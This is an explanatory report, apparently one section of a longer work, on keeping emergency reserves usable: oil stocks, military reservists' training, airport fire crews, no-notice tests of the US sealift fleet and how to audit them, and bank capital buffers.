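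A full test would also damage the reserve. The water dissolves some of the salt, so each release enlarges the caverns, and the department designed them to withstand only five complete emptyings. A short run at full speed would use up much less of a cavern's life, though the department would still need somewhere to send the oil.

#### A repair project that shrank

The department's $1.4 billion life-extension project was meant to restore the full 4.4 million barrels a day and keep all four sites working for another 25 years. In 2016 the department expected to finish it between 2022 and 2024.

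By 2023 the project was on course to exceed its budget and finish late. To stay under $1.4 billion, the department postponed a plant for removing gas from the oil and most security improvements at two sites. It also kept postponing all work at West Hackberry in Louisiana, and eventually dropped that site from the project. As of May 2026 it hoped to complete a reduced set of work at the other three sites by early 2028.

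Some causes were bad luck. The pandemic raised costs, and the 2022 release interrupted construction. Others were ordinary mistakes. A contractor installed valve controls too high to reach without a ladder and used the wrong paint inside a huge brine tank. The department had also bought equipment worth tens of millions of dollars for work it later cancelled, and was paying to store it.

#### What the reserve can deliver

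In December 2025 the department estimated that the reserve could release 2.7 million barrels a day, or 61 per cent of the design rate. At the estimated rate, it would deliver about 243 million of its 413 million barrels in 90 days. Construction and closed caverns had made more than a quarter of the oil inaccessible.

The shortfall is less serious than it sounds. Almost two-thirds of the missing capacity was at Big Hill in Texas, where construction had shut down the whole site. Low oil levels in the caverns at two other sites caused most of the rest. The 4.4 million figure also dates from 1996, when the United States imported much more of its oil, and the department hasn't reassessed it since. Commercial pipelines and terminals could take only about 3.4 million barrels a day. The country may now need less than the original rate, but nobody has decided how much.

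The wells are a more lasting problem. Oil and gas wells have an average design life of 20 to 30 years, and the reserve's second-newest is 38 years old. In May 2024 a well at Bryan Mound in Texas failed without warning, and as many as 400,000 barrels escaped. Most caverns at West Hackberry have only one well, so if it fails, the oil is out of reach until engineers drill another. The project's original plan included second wells there.

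The oil itself also changes in storage. It warms underground, which raises its vapour pressure, and it can then give off toxic and flammable gas at the surface. An expert committee found in 2023 that high vapour pressure or low stocks would prevent seven of the reserve's eight delivery streams from reaching their required maximum rates. It strongly recommended building the postponed gas-removal plant. Some officials aren't convinced that the plant is essential, because refineries are getting better at handling such oil. The question was still open in May 2026.

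#### Paying for the pumps

The department put the cost of clearing the backlog of major repairs at about $230 million. From 2014 to 2025 it committed an average of about $11 million a year to major maintenance, $28 million to routine maintenance and $15 million to the caverns. At $80 a barrel, the oil in the reserve at the end of 2025 was worth about $33 billion, so yearly upkeep outside the life-extension project came to less than 0.2 per cent of the oil's value. The reserve has had 16 major equipment failures since 2013, and officials told the auditors that they were holding it together with "Band-Aids".

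Congress may be starting to correct this. In July 2025 it provided $218 million for maintenance and repairs, more than the $171 million for buying oil. But the department planned to spend only about $20 million a year on major maintenance from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, clearing the existing backlog would take more than 11 years, even if nothing else broke.

A legal minimum for how much a reserve holds doesn't protect the equipment that delivers it. The IEA's 90-day rule counts barrels and deducts a flat 10 per cent, whether a site's pumps are new or broken. American law bars the president from ordering a limited release that would take the reserve below 252 million barrels, but this doesn't protect the wells. The department's figure of 4.4 million barrels a day does cover delivery, but it works more like a target than a legal minimum, since the reserve has been well short of it without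 any clear penalty.

A better legal minimum would set a rate of delivery as well as an amount. It might require the reserve to be able to release 2 million barrels of oil a day for 90 days, starting within 13 days, and count only oil that working wells can reach. A similar minimum for ventilators would count only machines with a current service certificate, so that a lapsed contract would show up as a shortfall within months.

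Maintenance also needs its own funding, so that it doesn't compete every year with buying more stock. GAO suggests letting the department keep part of what it earns from selling oil or leasing out its facilities. Private companies already lease three of the reserve's pipelines and a marine terminal, but the rent goes to the Treasury. Rent looks like the safer source, because a manager who depends on oil sales to pay for repairs has a reason to sell the reserve.

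## How to keep standby staff and reserve forces trained

Standby staff lose skills they don't practise, and they usually have another job. A law that creates a reserve of people therefore has to specify its size, whom the government may call up and when, whether they get their old jobs back afterwards, and how much they have to train.

### The legal structure of the American reserve

The U.S. Code's *Subtitle E* divides American reservists into a Ready Reserve, a Standby Reserve and a Retired Reserve. The Ready Reserve includes units that drill together and people who have left active service but still owe years of military service. The Standby Reserve is for people the government would call up later, often because their civilian jobs are essential.

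If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the government can call up reservists from all three groups and keep them on duty until six months after the war or emergency ends. If only the president declares the emergency, the government can call up at most a million members of the Ready Reserve, for up to two years.

The law authorises a Ready Reserve of 2.9 million people, far more than the reserve has. In practice, its size depends on the number Congress sets each year for the units that drill.

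A 1994 law protects reservists' jobs. It generally requires employers to take back workers who have been away on military service for up to five years in total, and to give them the position they would have reached had they stayed.

The U.S. Code's *Ready Reserve* provisions set a basic training minimum of 48 drills and 14 days of active duty a year. A drill usually lasts four hours and units normally fit four into a weekend, so the minimum amounts to 12 weekends and two weeks, or 38 days. The law also allows an alternative of up to 30 days' active duty, and regulations exempt most people outside the drilling units. Under the Code, the military can order a member who fails to train satisfactorily to do up to 45 more days, but the services decide what counts as satisfactory.

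### Finland's larger, less practised reserve

Finland has about 5.6 million people and plans for a wartime force of 280,000, nearly all of them reservists. Men serve 165, 255 or 347 days as conscripts and then join the reserve. Women can volunteer. The reserve has about 900,000 members in total, most of whom have no wartime post. A reform that raises the upper age limit to 65 should increase the reserve to about a million by 2031.

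Unlike the American law, which sets a minimum amount of training, the Finnish law sets a maximum. Over a reservist's whole time in the reserve, Finland can require at most 80 days of refresher training from an ordinary soldier, 150 from a specialist, and 200 from an officer or non-commissioned officer. For someone who finishes conscript service at 20 and stays in the reserve until 50, 80 days averages less than three a year. If the army retrained 28,000 members of its wartime force each year, it would take a decade to retrain the whole force.

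Finland thus gets a very large force for its population, and relies on long initial training and on having enough warning to hold refresher courses before a war. The United States pays for a smaller share of its population to practise much more often. Which approach is better depends partly on how quickly people forget their training.

### How quickly people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 189 measurements from 53 articles. In most of the original studies, people trained in a task, took a test immediately, and took another after a period without practice. The review expresses the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

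| Time without practice | Number of measurements | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

A loss of 1.27 standard deviations means that the average person, after more than a year, would score about as well as someone in the bottom tenth of a newly trained group. The article wrongly describes this loss as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level. Standard deviations measure where people rank, not what percentage of their ability they keep.

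People seem to have lost more skill after ten days than after two months, presumably because different studies tested different tasks. About 88 per cent of the measurements came from laboratories, and only three covered more than a year. The comparison between kinds of task is based on more data. People lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on mental ones. They also lost about three times as much on tests of accuracy as on tests of speed, so someone out of practice may work as fast as before but make more mistakes.

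Another review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only research relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss of 0.38. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

The most thorough estimates come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as medical procedures. It estimates that people lose half of the performance they gained from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by tests that combine the two.

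Even these figures are uncertain for long gaps in practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the same research in more detail. Almost half of the gaps in the main analysis were shorter than a week, and only 29 of 493 were longer than six months. The estimates for a year therefore depend on a straight line fitted mostly to much shorter gaps. In the unpublished studies, accuracy barely got worse as the gap grew.

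Field results can be worse than the averages. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. Nearly all of them would still have counted as competent under a certificate valid for two years.

### How often to retrain

Tatel's estimates give a rough guide to how often refreshers are needed. The table shows how much of the benefit of training remains just before the next refresher, and on average between refreshers. The figures for one month and all the averages are calculated from Tatel's fitted line.

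| Time between refreshers | Accuracy, lowest | Accuracy, average | Speed, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 81% | 89% |
| 3 months | 68% | 76% | 83% |
| 6 months | 52% | 68% | 72% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 52% |

The averages matter because an emergency can come at any time. Moving from yearly to half-yearly refreshers raises the lowest level of accuracy by 32 percentage points for one extra session a year, while moving from quarterly to monthly adds only 10 points for eight extra sessions. If mistakes are dangerous, two to four refreshers a year seem a sensible starting point. A yearly refresher may be enough for skills where speed matters more.

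The calculation assumes that each refresher restores the whole skill and that people then forget at the same rate as before. Experienced staff probably forget more slowly than the people in most of these studies, who were newly trained. But a short refresher may not be enough. Tatel cites research on Israeli tank crews in which simple exercises often failed to restore skills. A manager can get better numbers than these averages by testing staff before each refresher as well as after it. If most staff pass the test beforehand, the interval can be longer.

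Testing people also has an advantage over testing machines. Starting a standby generator wears it out, but a test gives a person practice.

### Drills, active service and civilian jobs

Periodic drills let a reserve practise what it would do in an emergency, alongside the same colleagues. But a fixed number of drill days doesn't ensure enough practice of any particular skill. A unit that has 12 skills to maintain and practises one each monthly drill weekend will practise each skill once a year, which on Tatel's figures isn't enough to stay accurate.

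Drills also depend on the budget, despite the legal minimum. In *Official Addendum to Statement of Maj. Gen. John B. Hashem*, written for an American reservists' association, Hashem (2026) complains that routine drills and many of the two-week training periods stop when Congress fails to pass a budget in time.

Hashem puts the personnel cost of a reservist at about 31 per cent of that of a full-time member of the forces, before counting benefits such as health insurance. But if a full-time soldier works 230 days a year and a reservist trains for 38, each day of the reservist's time costs nearly twice as much. This is partly because reserve budgets also pay some full-time staff. Hashem says reservists save $290 billion a year, but this is a saving only if the country would otherwise have employed them all full time.

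Complex equipment may need more practice than a part-timer gets. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), testimony by a director at the GAO, reports 298 accidents on non-combat flights by National Guard helicopters between 2012 and 2021. Most were due to human error, and the GAO urged the services to deal with obstacles to pilot training. We can't tell whether these pilots were worse than full-time ones without knowing how many hours each group flew. Practice can also be dangerous. The GAO found that about 80 per cent of more than 3,600 non-combat accidents among American special operations forces happened in training.

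Rotating reservists through active service gives them real work under real conditions. Those conditions seem to matter, since Arthur and colleagues found an average skill loss of 0.94 standard deviations when the later test resembled the original one and 2.07 when it didn't, although only four measurements support the second figure. But active service maintains only the skills reservists use there. Tatel describes military doctors who returned from deployment lacking confidence in procedures they had seldom performed while away.

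A civilian job that uses the same skill is the cheapest way to keep it current, because the civilian employer pays for the practice. An emergency nurse treats patients every week, so the army doesn't need to use drill weekends for basic care. It still has to teach what the hospital doesn't, such as working in a tent with few supplies, and can use its few training days for that. However, a reserve built this way depends on people whose civilian employers may need them at the same time.

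### Airport fire crews

Airport firefighters are full-time standby staff because serious aircraft fires are rare but can become lethal very quickly. The equipment they are required to have depends on the aircraft that use the airport.

ICAO's *Airport Services Manual* (2014), from the UN's aviation agency, sorts airports into ten categories by the length and width of the largest aircraft that normally use them. If those aircraft make fewer than 700 take-offs and landings in the busiest three months, the airport may drop one category. For example, an airport with 300 take-offs and landings by the Boeing 737-900ER, a category 7 aircraft, and 800 by smaller category 6 aircraft in those months can equip itself for category 6.

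ICAO calculates the amount of water crews need for making foam from the aircraft's length and width. For an aircraft 18 metres long and 3 metres wide, the area at risk from burning fuel is a strip 18 metres long and 17 metres wide, or 306 square metres. ICAO assumes that crews need to cover two-thirds of that, or 204 square metres. With the weakest approved foam, they need 8.2 litres per square metre to reduce the fire by 90 per cent within a minute, which takes 1,673 litres. Another 30 per cent to keep the fire under control brings the total to 2,175 litres. This is a planning scenario like the Pentagon's two wars, but engineers can test it by burning fuel.

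The United States uses a simpler scale. The *Aircraft rescue and firefighting* rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, set five levels based on aircraft length. An airport's level depends on the longest group of aircraft with at least five departures a day. An airport that tests only itself is unlikely to fail, so the federal regulator can demand a demonstration of readiness. The first vehicle must reach the midpoint of the farthest runway that airlines use and start spraying within three minutes of the alarm. The other required vehicles have four minutes.

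The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) explains in *FAQ n.140168* that crews should meet a three-minute limit in good visibility and surface conditions, and aim for two minutes as far as is reasonable and feasible.

The eCFR requires US airports to have enough firefighters to drive the vehicles, meet the response times and spray at the required rate, but it doesn't set a number. This makes it harder for an airport to meet the requirement with staff who can't do the job, though an inspector has to watch a demonstration instead of reading a staff list.

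Each firefighter must take part in a live-fire drill before starting work and at least once every 12 months after that. Going by Tatel's averages, accuracy would be very low by the end of the year if the yearly drill were the only practice. But firefighters can practise many parts of the job while they wait for calls, when the airport is already paying them. The FAA, the American regulator, describes recurrent training as training provided "as often as necessary", so the yearly drill is a minimum.

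A crew practising at a distant site can't reach the runway in three minutes, so a busy airport needs a second crew to cover for it. The crew at a quiet airport can train between flights, because cover is required only from 15 minutes before each airline take-off or landing until 15 minutes after, according to the eCFR. Firefighters also have to practise with the police, hospitals and other services. ICAO's *Annex 14* requires airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least every two years, with partial exercises in between to check that they have fixed any faults it revealed. Alternatively, they can run a series of smaller tests that ends in a full-scale exercise within three years.

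The best part of the American rule covers vehicle breakdowns. The airport must replace a broken-down vehicle immediately or warn the regulator and the airlines. If it can't restore the required level within 48 hours, it normally has to limit flights to aircraft that its remaining equipment can protect. A shortfall therefore costs the airport money within days and also reduces the reserve it is required to have. This works because the airport can scale back the activity that creates the danger, which an army at war can't do.

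### Reservists with two emergency jobs

Suppose a region has 1,000 nurses, 60 of whom are army reservists. In a crisis, the hospitals plan to have all 1,000 and the army plans to have its 60, so together they are counting on 1,060 nurses. This double counting makes no difference in a small emergency, but in a war that fills both field hospitals and civilian ones, they would be 60 nurses short between them.

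The overlap between military and civilian needs is probably large in some skills. Hashem says the Army Reserve provides more than 90 per cent of certain support forces that the army needs in a war zone, in fields including medicine, engineering and supply. Civilians need the same skills in a crisis. The American defence law for 2026 ordered a study of how quickly the country could mobilise for a war in the Indo-Pacific. The study has to include an inventory of reservists' civilian skills, which suggests that the Pentagon didn't have a complete one.

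American law requires the armed services to screen the Ready Reserve continuously and not to keep more people with critical civilian skills than they need. The military can move someone with an essential civilian job to the Standby Reserve. Finnish employers can apply in peacetime to keep key staff in their civilian jobs during a war. Both systems depend on employers knowing who their reservists are and reporting changes. They also force the government to decide in advance whether a nurse, for example, will serve in the military or stay at a civilian hospital, which is much easier than deciding during a war.

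### Units that exist on paper

A unit can have its full authorised strength and still be unable to do its job. Suppose the law requires 100 people and 90 per cent of the posts are filled. An inspector who looked only at the list of names would count 90 people. But if 85 per cent of them can report for duty, and 80 per cent of those who report have current skills, only about 61 could do the job.

Recent audits suggest that even full-time forces struggle to know how many staff are available. Maurer told the Senate in March 2026 that the US Navy doesn't fill all the required posts on its ships. Some of the sailors assigned to a ship are ill or on temporary duty elsewhere, and the navy didn't track how many. In a GAO survey, 63 per cent of ships' executive officers said it was at least moderately difficult to make repairs at sea with the sailors they had. The GAO found the navy's crewing data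 unreliable in April 2024, and the navy still had to act on the GAO's recommendations in February 2026.

These problems concern active crews, who see their officers every day. Reservists who meet once a month, or once in ten years, are harder to count. In October 1978 the Pentagon and 30 civilian agencies ran an exercise called Nifty Nugget, which simulated a mobilisation for a war in Europe. According to Hashem, it exposed serious flaws in the databases and procedures for finding reservists who didn't belong to units.

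A unit can also have enough people in total but too few with a particular skill. Officials told the GAO that only two technicians had the training for one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. Losing one would hardly change the number of air force technicians but would halve the number who could do that work. A training minimum should therefore apply separately to each skill that a unit can't do without, and count only people who have recently passed a test in it.

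### When the reserve becomes ordinary labour

Governments are tempted to use reservists because they are already trained, the law provides a way to call them up, and using them can be easier than persuading a legislature to pay for a larger permanent force. Hashem describes how the American reserve, once held ready for a major war, came into continuous use after the 1991 Gulf War. During the peak years of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, reservists made up more than 40 per cent of the forces deployed to combat zones. In March 2026 an Iranian drone strike in Kuwait killed six Army Reserve soldiers.

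Deploying reservists gives them more realistic practice than any drill and shows commanders which units work. But a unit already abroad can't respond to a new emergency. Suppose each unit deploys one year in five and the government promises not to call it up again in the following year. Out of 100 units, 20 are away and 20 are resting, so 60 are available. In a desperate emergency the government could break its promise to the resting units, but fewer people would probably stay in the reserve afterwards.

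Frequent call-ups also make employers less willing to support reservists. A firm can manage without an engineer for two weeks a year more easily than for one year in five. Job protection gives the engineer a right to return, but it doesn't cover the firm's cost of finding a replacement. Employers who avoid hiring reservists are also hard to catch. Small firms are affected most because they have fewer people to share the work.

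A legal minimum can limit this by counting only people who are neither deployed nor resting. If the country in the example had to keep 80 units available, it would have to recruit more units or use the existing ones less. Planners would then have to include the cost of replacing standby capacity when deciding whether to use reservists for routine work.

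## How to check that the reserve exists and works

Legislators and auditors usually learn about a reserve from whoever holds it. The holder gets into trouble for the faults it reports but seldom for those it hides, and because the reserve is idle, there are no customers to notice faults and complain. An overseer who can't trust the holder's reports can order some units into service without warning, which is called a no-notice activation.

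The United States has tested its reserve cargo ships this way since 1994, in exercises called Turbo Activation. DVIDS, the American military's media service, says they usually involve only a few ships. In September 2019 the military ordered out 33, more than half the fleet, and later released the results.

### The sealift test of September 2019

The fleet had 61 ships, which were 44 years old on average. Military Sealift Command, part of the Navy, looked after 15, and the Maritime Administration, a civilian agency, looked after the other 46. Between emergencies, the ships stay in port with small crews. Once called, they have 120 hours to become fully operational.

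US Transportation Command, which would use the ships in a war, ordered out 28 of them on 16 September, three more on the 18th and two more on the 21st. *Turbo Activation*, by the maritime historian Mercogliano (2019), summarizes the findings of the command's own report from that December.

The command calculated three rates. When the orders went out, 22 of the 61 ships were already listed as unfit for their mission, up from 13 six months earlier, which left 39 ships, or 63.9 per cent, "ready for tasking". Of the 33 ships ordered out, 27, or 81.8 per cent, were ready for sea in time. At sea, the crews tested the engines, steering, anchor gear and other systems, and the command put the success rate at 77.8 per cent. Multiplying the three rates gives 40.7 per cent, against a goal of 85. In cargo space, that is a little over 4.2 million of the fleet's 10.5 million square feet.

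The most valuable ships did badly. Four of those tested belonged to the newest class, each with room for about 350,000 square feet of cargo and a design speed of 24 knots. None completed its speed run. *Fisher* could do only 18 knots because the bolts holding a turbocharger had sheared, and *Benavidez* ran hot and reached only 16.4 knots. *Mendonca* had engine trouble that cast doubt on whether it could cross an ocean.

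### Is it fair to multiply the rates?

Multiplying the rates is correct if each one counts only the ships that passed the previous stage. Out of 100 ships, 64 would be fit to call, 52 of those would be ready on time, and 41 of those would work properly at sea. The 2019 figures roughly fit this pattern. The 33 ships could all have come from the 39 rated fit, and 21 successes out of 27 would give 77.8 per cent, so the command probably scored only the ships that were on time. But Mercogliano mentions nine ships with significant faults at sea, and one of the worst, *Fisher*, had also been late. If the command counted any ship as a failure twice, the result is slightly too low.

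A more common complaint is about the weather. Tropical Storm Imelda delayed two of the six late ships, both in Beaumont, Texas. A third, *Regulus*, couldn't get under a bridge at Port Arthur. The other three had a faulty data recorder, a faulty valve and a cabin fire, respectively.

The storm makes little difference to the conclusion. Counting the three Texas ships as on time raises the second rate to 90.9 per cent and the overall result to 45.2 per cent. Even if all 33 ships had been on time, the overall result would have been only 49.7 per cent. Someone judging the maintenance crews should probably excuse the storm delays, but someone estimating what the army would get in a war should count them, because storms hit the Gulf coast in wartime too. The bridge will also still be there, and officials planned to lower the ship's mast.

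Most of the shortfall came from the 22 ships that were out of action before the test began. Ten of them were rated C-5, which on the Maritime Administration's scale means major scheduled maintenance. Old ships need such work, so it isn't a sign of neglect. But a fleet of 61 can meet an 85 per cent goal only if at most nine ships are unavailable, so those ten alone made the goal impossible.

The goals were also inconsistent. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) gives the target for readiness within five days as 80 per cent, which the ships narrowly beat. A fleet that only meets 80 per cent at one stage can't reach the overall goal of 85 per cent. That would require each of the three stages to succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

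The multiplication understates the fleet's capacity in one respect, because it counts a slow ship as if it never arrived. On a crossing of 6,000 nautical miles, *Benavidez* would take about 15 days at 16.4 knots instead of ten at full speed. Its cargo would be late but still useful. The 40.7 per cent therefore estimates the share of the fleet that would have performed as specified, and somewhat more would have arrived eventually.

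### Finding the crews

The 33 ships had 333 mariners aboard when the test began and needed 683 more. The storm delayed some of them, but the command otherwise had no significant trouble finding mariners, and it judged their numbers and skills satisfactory.

This is good evidence about the first week of a war but not about the months after it. Mercogliano points out that the unions advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages, so mariners could take one between permanent jobs. The command's report didn't show where the 683 came from. Some may have been people whom commercial ships would also need in a war, which is the same double counting as with nurses who are army reservists. Sixteen of the ships ran on steam, which commercial shipping was phasing out, so engineers who understand it will be harder to find.

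At the same rate, all 61 ships would need about 1,260 extra mariners, and a long war would also need relief crews. Mark Buzby, who then ran the Maritime Administration, told Defense News the test supported his view that there were enough mariners to get the ships moving. He had long said that a prolonged effort would suffer.

An overseer could test the reserve of mariners without sending any ships to sea. It could ask a random sample of the mariners on the list whether they could leave within five days for a six-month voyage, and check their answers with their current employers.

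### Ships that were ready only on paper

A phantom stock is a reserve that appears in the records but isn't there or doesn't work. In the crudest case, the goods don't exist. Suppose a company must keep grain in ten warehouses and two are empty. An inspector who announces each visit a week ahead may never find an empty one, because the company can move grain into it before the visit. If inspectors arrive unannounced at three randomly chosen warehouses on the same morning, they have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one empty.

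The American ships existed, but the records overstated what they could do. In January 2020, four months after the test, the Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* found inaccurate readiness reports from fiscal years 2017 and 2018 for all 15 ships that Military Sealift Command ran.

Inspectors from the command and the Coast Guard looked for faults and gave their findings to the ship's captain, who worked for a contractor. If a serious fault would take more than 48 hours to fix, the captain had to report it to the command, which updated a readiness database. War planners used the database to work out when equipment would arrive.

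The auditors found 32 cases in which inspectors had recorded a fault that the auditors thought should have made the ship unavailable. The contractors had filed the required report in only four of them. *Benavidez* stayed listed as available for 43 days with sheared turbocharger bolts much like those that later slowed *Fisher*.

Not all of the errors were deliberate. In one case the contractor reported serious engine trouble, but the command failed to update the database. Three ships were available more often than the database showed. The command had no procedure for checking the inspection reports, the captains' reports and the database against one another, because it thought captains were the best judges of their own ships. The auditors found most of this by comparing documents the government already had.

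The Maritime Administration used a more lenient scale, which counted a ship with a serious fault as available if the crew could fix the fault within five days. That is reasonable for a ship with five days' notice, but the command counted both kinds of ship together as if the ratings meant the same thing. The agency gave the auditors inspection reports for seven ships, and the auditors judged that it had overstated the readiness of three. On one of the three, *Cape Race*, the rudder had not responded when a Coast Guard inspector tried the second steering pump. The fault was unresolved for 127 days, and the database showed the ship as available for 99 of them.

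Transportation Command disputed the findings on its own ships. It argued that a "major" fault doesn't always stop a ship from sailing and that the auditors had misunderstood complex engineering. It has a point about the definition, so the count of 28 missing reports out of 32 may be too high. But Military Sealift Command had told the auditors that an expert had cleared *Benavidez* to sail despite the bolts, and it didn't provide the expert's assessment when they asked for it. The finding on *Cape Race* doesn't depend on the disputed definition, because the Coast Guard had required a working pump before departure. When the audit came out, four of its six recommendations were still unresolved.

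### What has happened to the fleet since

In 2018 the Navy planned to extend the lives of 31 old ships, buy an estimated 26 used ones and build new ones. By February 2025 it had extended the lives of six and bought seven, but had not started building any, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025).

Officials said that extending the life of old ships was increasingly expensive and typically didn't make them more reliable. Congress had capped purchases of used foreign-built ships at ten, and there was no American market for used ships of the type the Navy needed. The Navy had cancelled its new ship design in 2019 because of the cost.

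Seven ships in seven years is about the average pace required, since the Navy estimated that it would need 26 used ships over 30 years. The plan gave no completion dates for the purchases or the life extensions, so it is hard to say how late they are. The auditors recommended reviewing the plan every year and setting realistic milestones. The Navy disagreed, so the recommendation remained open.

Old ships have meanwhile been leaving the fleet. General Randall Reed, head of Transportation Command, told the Senate that the 46 ships that vehicles can drive onto had a median age of 47 years (Reed, 2025, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). He was concerned about their falling capacity, readiness and availability. A year later, he reported that 14 ships were retiring over two fiscal years (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). Ships that had stored army equipment replaced them, adding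 nearly two million square feet, but another 11 are due to retire between 2027 and 2031. Three of the seven used ships were in service.

Reed doesn't say in either statement what share of the ships start when called. The available accounts of later tests don't give that figure either, so we can't tell from them whether the fleet has improved on 40.7 per cent. gCaptain, a shipping news site, described a Turbo Activation during the pandemic before its results were known. It noted that some ships of every class had stayed behind, where they could have supplied parts or crew to the ones being tested. Bryson (2026), in a photo caption in *TURBO*, reports that an exercise in June 2026 included unloading cargo at a Virginia port, but gives no pass rate.

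Including cargo is an improvement. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* had criticised the tests as unrealistic. It also found that the ships' deadlines were earlier than the rest of the delivery system could reasonably support. If an army's tanks take ten days to reach the port, there is little point in paying for a ship that is ready in five. Testing the whole chain shows which part is slowest.

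### How many units to test

An overseer can rarely test every unit. If 10 per cent of the units in a large reserve are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen units all work is 0.9^n. This is 5.2 per cent for 28 units and 4.7 per cent for 29, so an overseer who wants at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a faulty unit has to test 29.

More generally, if a share f of the units is faulty, the overseer needs to test n units, where n is the smallest number for which (1 − f)^n is at most 0.05. For small f, n is roughly 3/f.

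| Share of units that are faulty | Tests needed to find at least one (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a tenth of a large reserve is faulty, testing 29 randomly chosen units gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty unit, whether the reserve holds 1,000 ventilators or 100,000. A small reserve needs fewer tests. If six of 61 ships are faulty, testing 23 gives about the same chance.

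The test also has to be able to reveal the fault. Starting *Fisher*'s engines in port wouldn't have shown that the ship could do only 18 knots. If 10 per cent of the units in a reserve are faulty but the test detects only half of those, only 5 per cent will fail it, and the overseer needs 59 tests instead of 29.

A reserve can meet its legal minimum even if a test finds a faulty unit. Suppose the law requires more than 85 per cent of units to work. If 19 randomly chosen units all work, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that the reserve complies. But a reserve in which 95 per cent of units work would pass 19 tests in a row only 38 per cent of the time. Testing 40 units and allowing two failures is fairer to holders of good reserves. A reserve at 85 per cent is about as unlikely to pass as before, but one at 95 per cent now passes 68 per cent of the time.

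All these figures assume that units fail independently, so the overseer should also call many of them at once to find the faults they share. In 2019 the large number of ships strained the same pool of mariners and repair services, which a test of three ships wouldn't have done. How often to repeat the test depends on how fast hidden faults build up, as with the standby generator.

### What the law should require

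A law that sets a minimum should also say how someone will check it. It needs at least these provisions:

- The tester draws units at random from the holder's complete list, including those the holder says are under repair.
- The holder learns which units the tester has chosen only when the readiness time starts to run.
- The tester doesn't report to the holder or depend on it for money, and can see other agencies' inspection records.
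- The tester publishes the number of units called, the number that worked and the reasons for each failure, by a fixed date.
- Failing the test has an automatic cost, and concealing a fault costs more than reporting it.

The 2019 check was only partly independent. Transportation Command would need the ships in a war, so it had good reason to want the truth about them. But Military Sealift Command is one of its components. Transportation Command had also been warning Congress about the fleet's condition, so a bad result helped the case for new ships. A national audit office would have neither problem, though it would have to hire people who understand marine engines.

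Military holders will object that publishing the results shows an enemy what doesn't work. The tester can meet much of this objection by publishing only overall rates and sending the units' names to a legislative committee in private. Secrecy rules also aren't always consistent. The fleet's readiness target is blacked out in the public version of the Inspector General's 2020 audit, although the command's report had given a goal of 85 per cent a month earlier.

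If the holder receives an availability payment, the overseer can calculate how large the penalty for hiding a fault must be. Suppose the payment is $10,000 a day for each unit, and the overseer tests every unit once a year on a random day. A holder who hides a fault for 43 days keeps $430,000 that it should have lost. The chance that the test falls within those days is 43/365, or about 12 per cent, so hiding the fault is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than $3.65 million, which is one year's payment. This threshold is the same however long the fault lasts, because the money kept and the chance of being caught rise in proportion. If the overseer tests only half of the units each year, the penalty has to exceed two years' payment.

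Military Sealift Command's sanction was much milder. It could file a discrepancy report, which might count against a contractor in a later bid, and after the audit it promised to file more. Fines make even less sense when the holder is a government department, since they only move public money around. The law could instead remove the failed unit from the official total until it passes another test, and require the department to rent a replacement from its own budget if its removal puts the reserve below the minimum.

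## When to release the reserve, how to refill it and how minimums get lowered

The British economist Charles Goodhart tells a story about arriving at a London airport on a rainy night and finding one taxi at the stand. The driver couldn't take him, because the rules required one taxi to be there at all times. They had to wait for the next cab, and none came. *Like Taxi Drivers Disappearing in the Rain?* (Tallman, 2026) uses the story to introduce historical research on whether banks use the reserves that regulators make them hold.

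The rule would make more sense if it let the taxi leave and required the company to send another within, say, 30 minutes. That adds a release rule, which sets when someone may use the reserve and how far they may draw it down, and a duty to refill it. The stand would be empty for up to half an hour, and a second passenger might get wet. Keeping two taxis there would help, but the law would still have to let the last one leave, because otherwise the company would be paying for a taxi nobody could use.

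### Banks that hesitate to use their buffers

Banking has the same problem. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses. International rules from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, require a minimum amount of capital and a buffer on top. A bank may use the buffer in bad times, but it must then limit dividends and bonuses.

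Suppose a bank has a minimum of €4.5 billion and a buffer of €2.5 billion, and holds €7.5 billion of capital. It can lose €3 billion before it breaches the minimum. But if its managers refuse to touch the buffer, they will start cutting lending after losing €0.5 billion, and the buffer that the regulator required will do nothing for borrowers.

The Basel Committee (2022) found some indications that banks with more capital above their requirements lent more during the pandemic, as we would expect if banks close to the buffer were trying not to use it. The committee also found further evidence that temporary cuts in capital requirements supported lending. It found only limited evidence that banks' reluctance to use their liquidity buffers, which are cash and easily sold assets held against sudden withdrawals, had affected their lending.

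None of this proves that banks were afraid to use their capital buffers. Banks with little spare capital may have had weaker borrowers. Governments also supported so many firms and households in 2020 that few banks suffered the losses the buffers are meant to absorb. Still, a bank has good reasons to avoid using its buffer. If it does, shareholders lose dividends, and investors may take the move as a sign of trouble.

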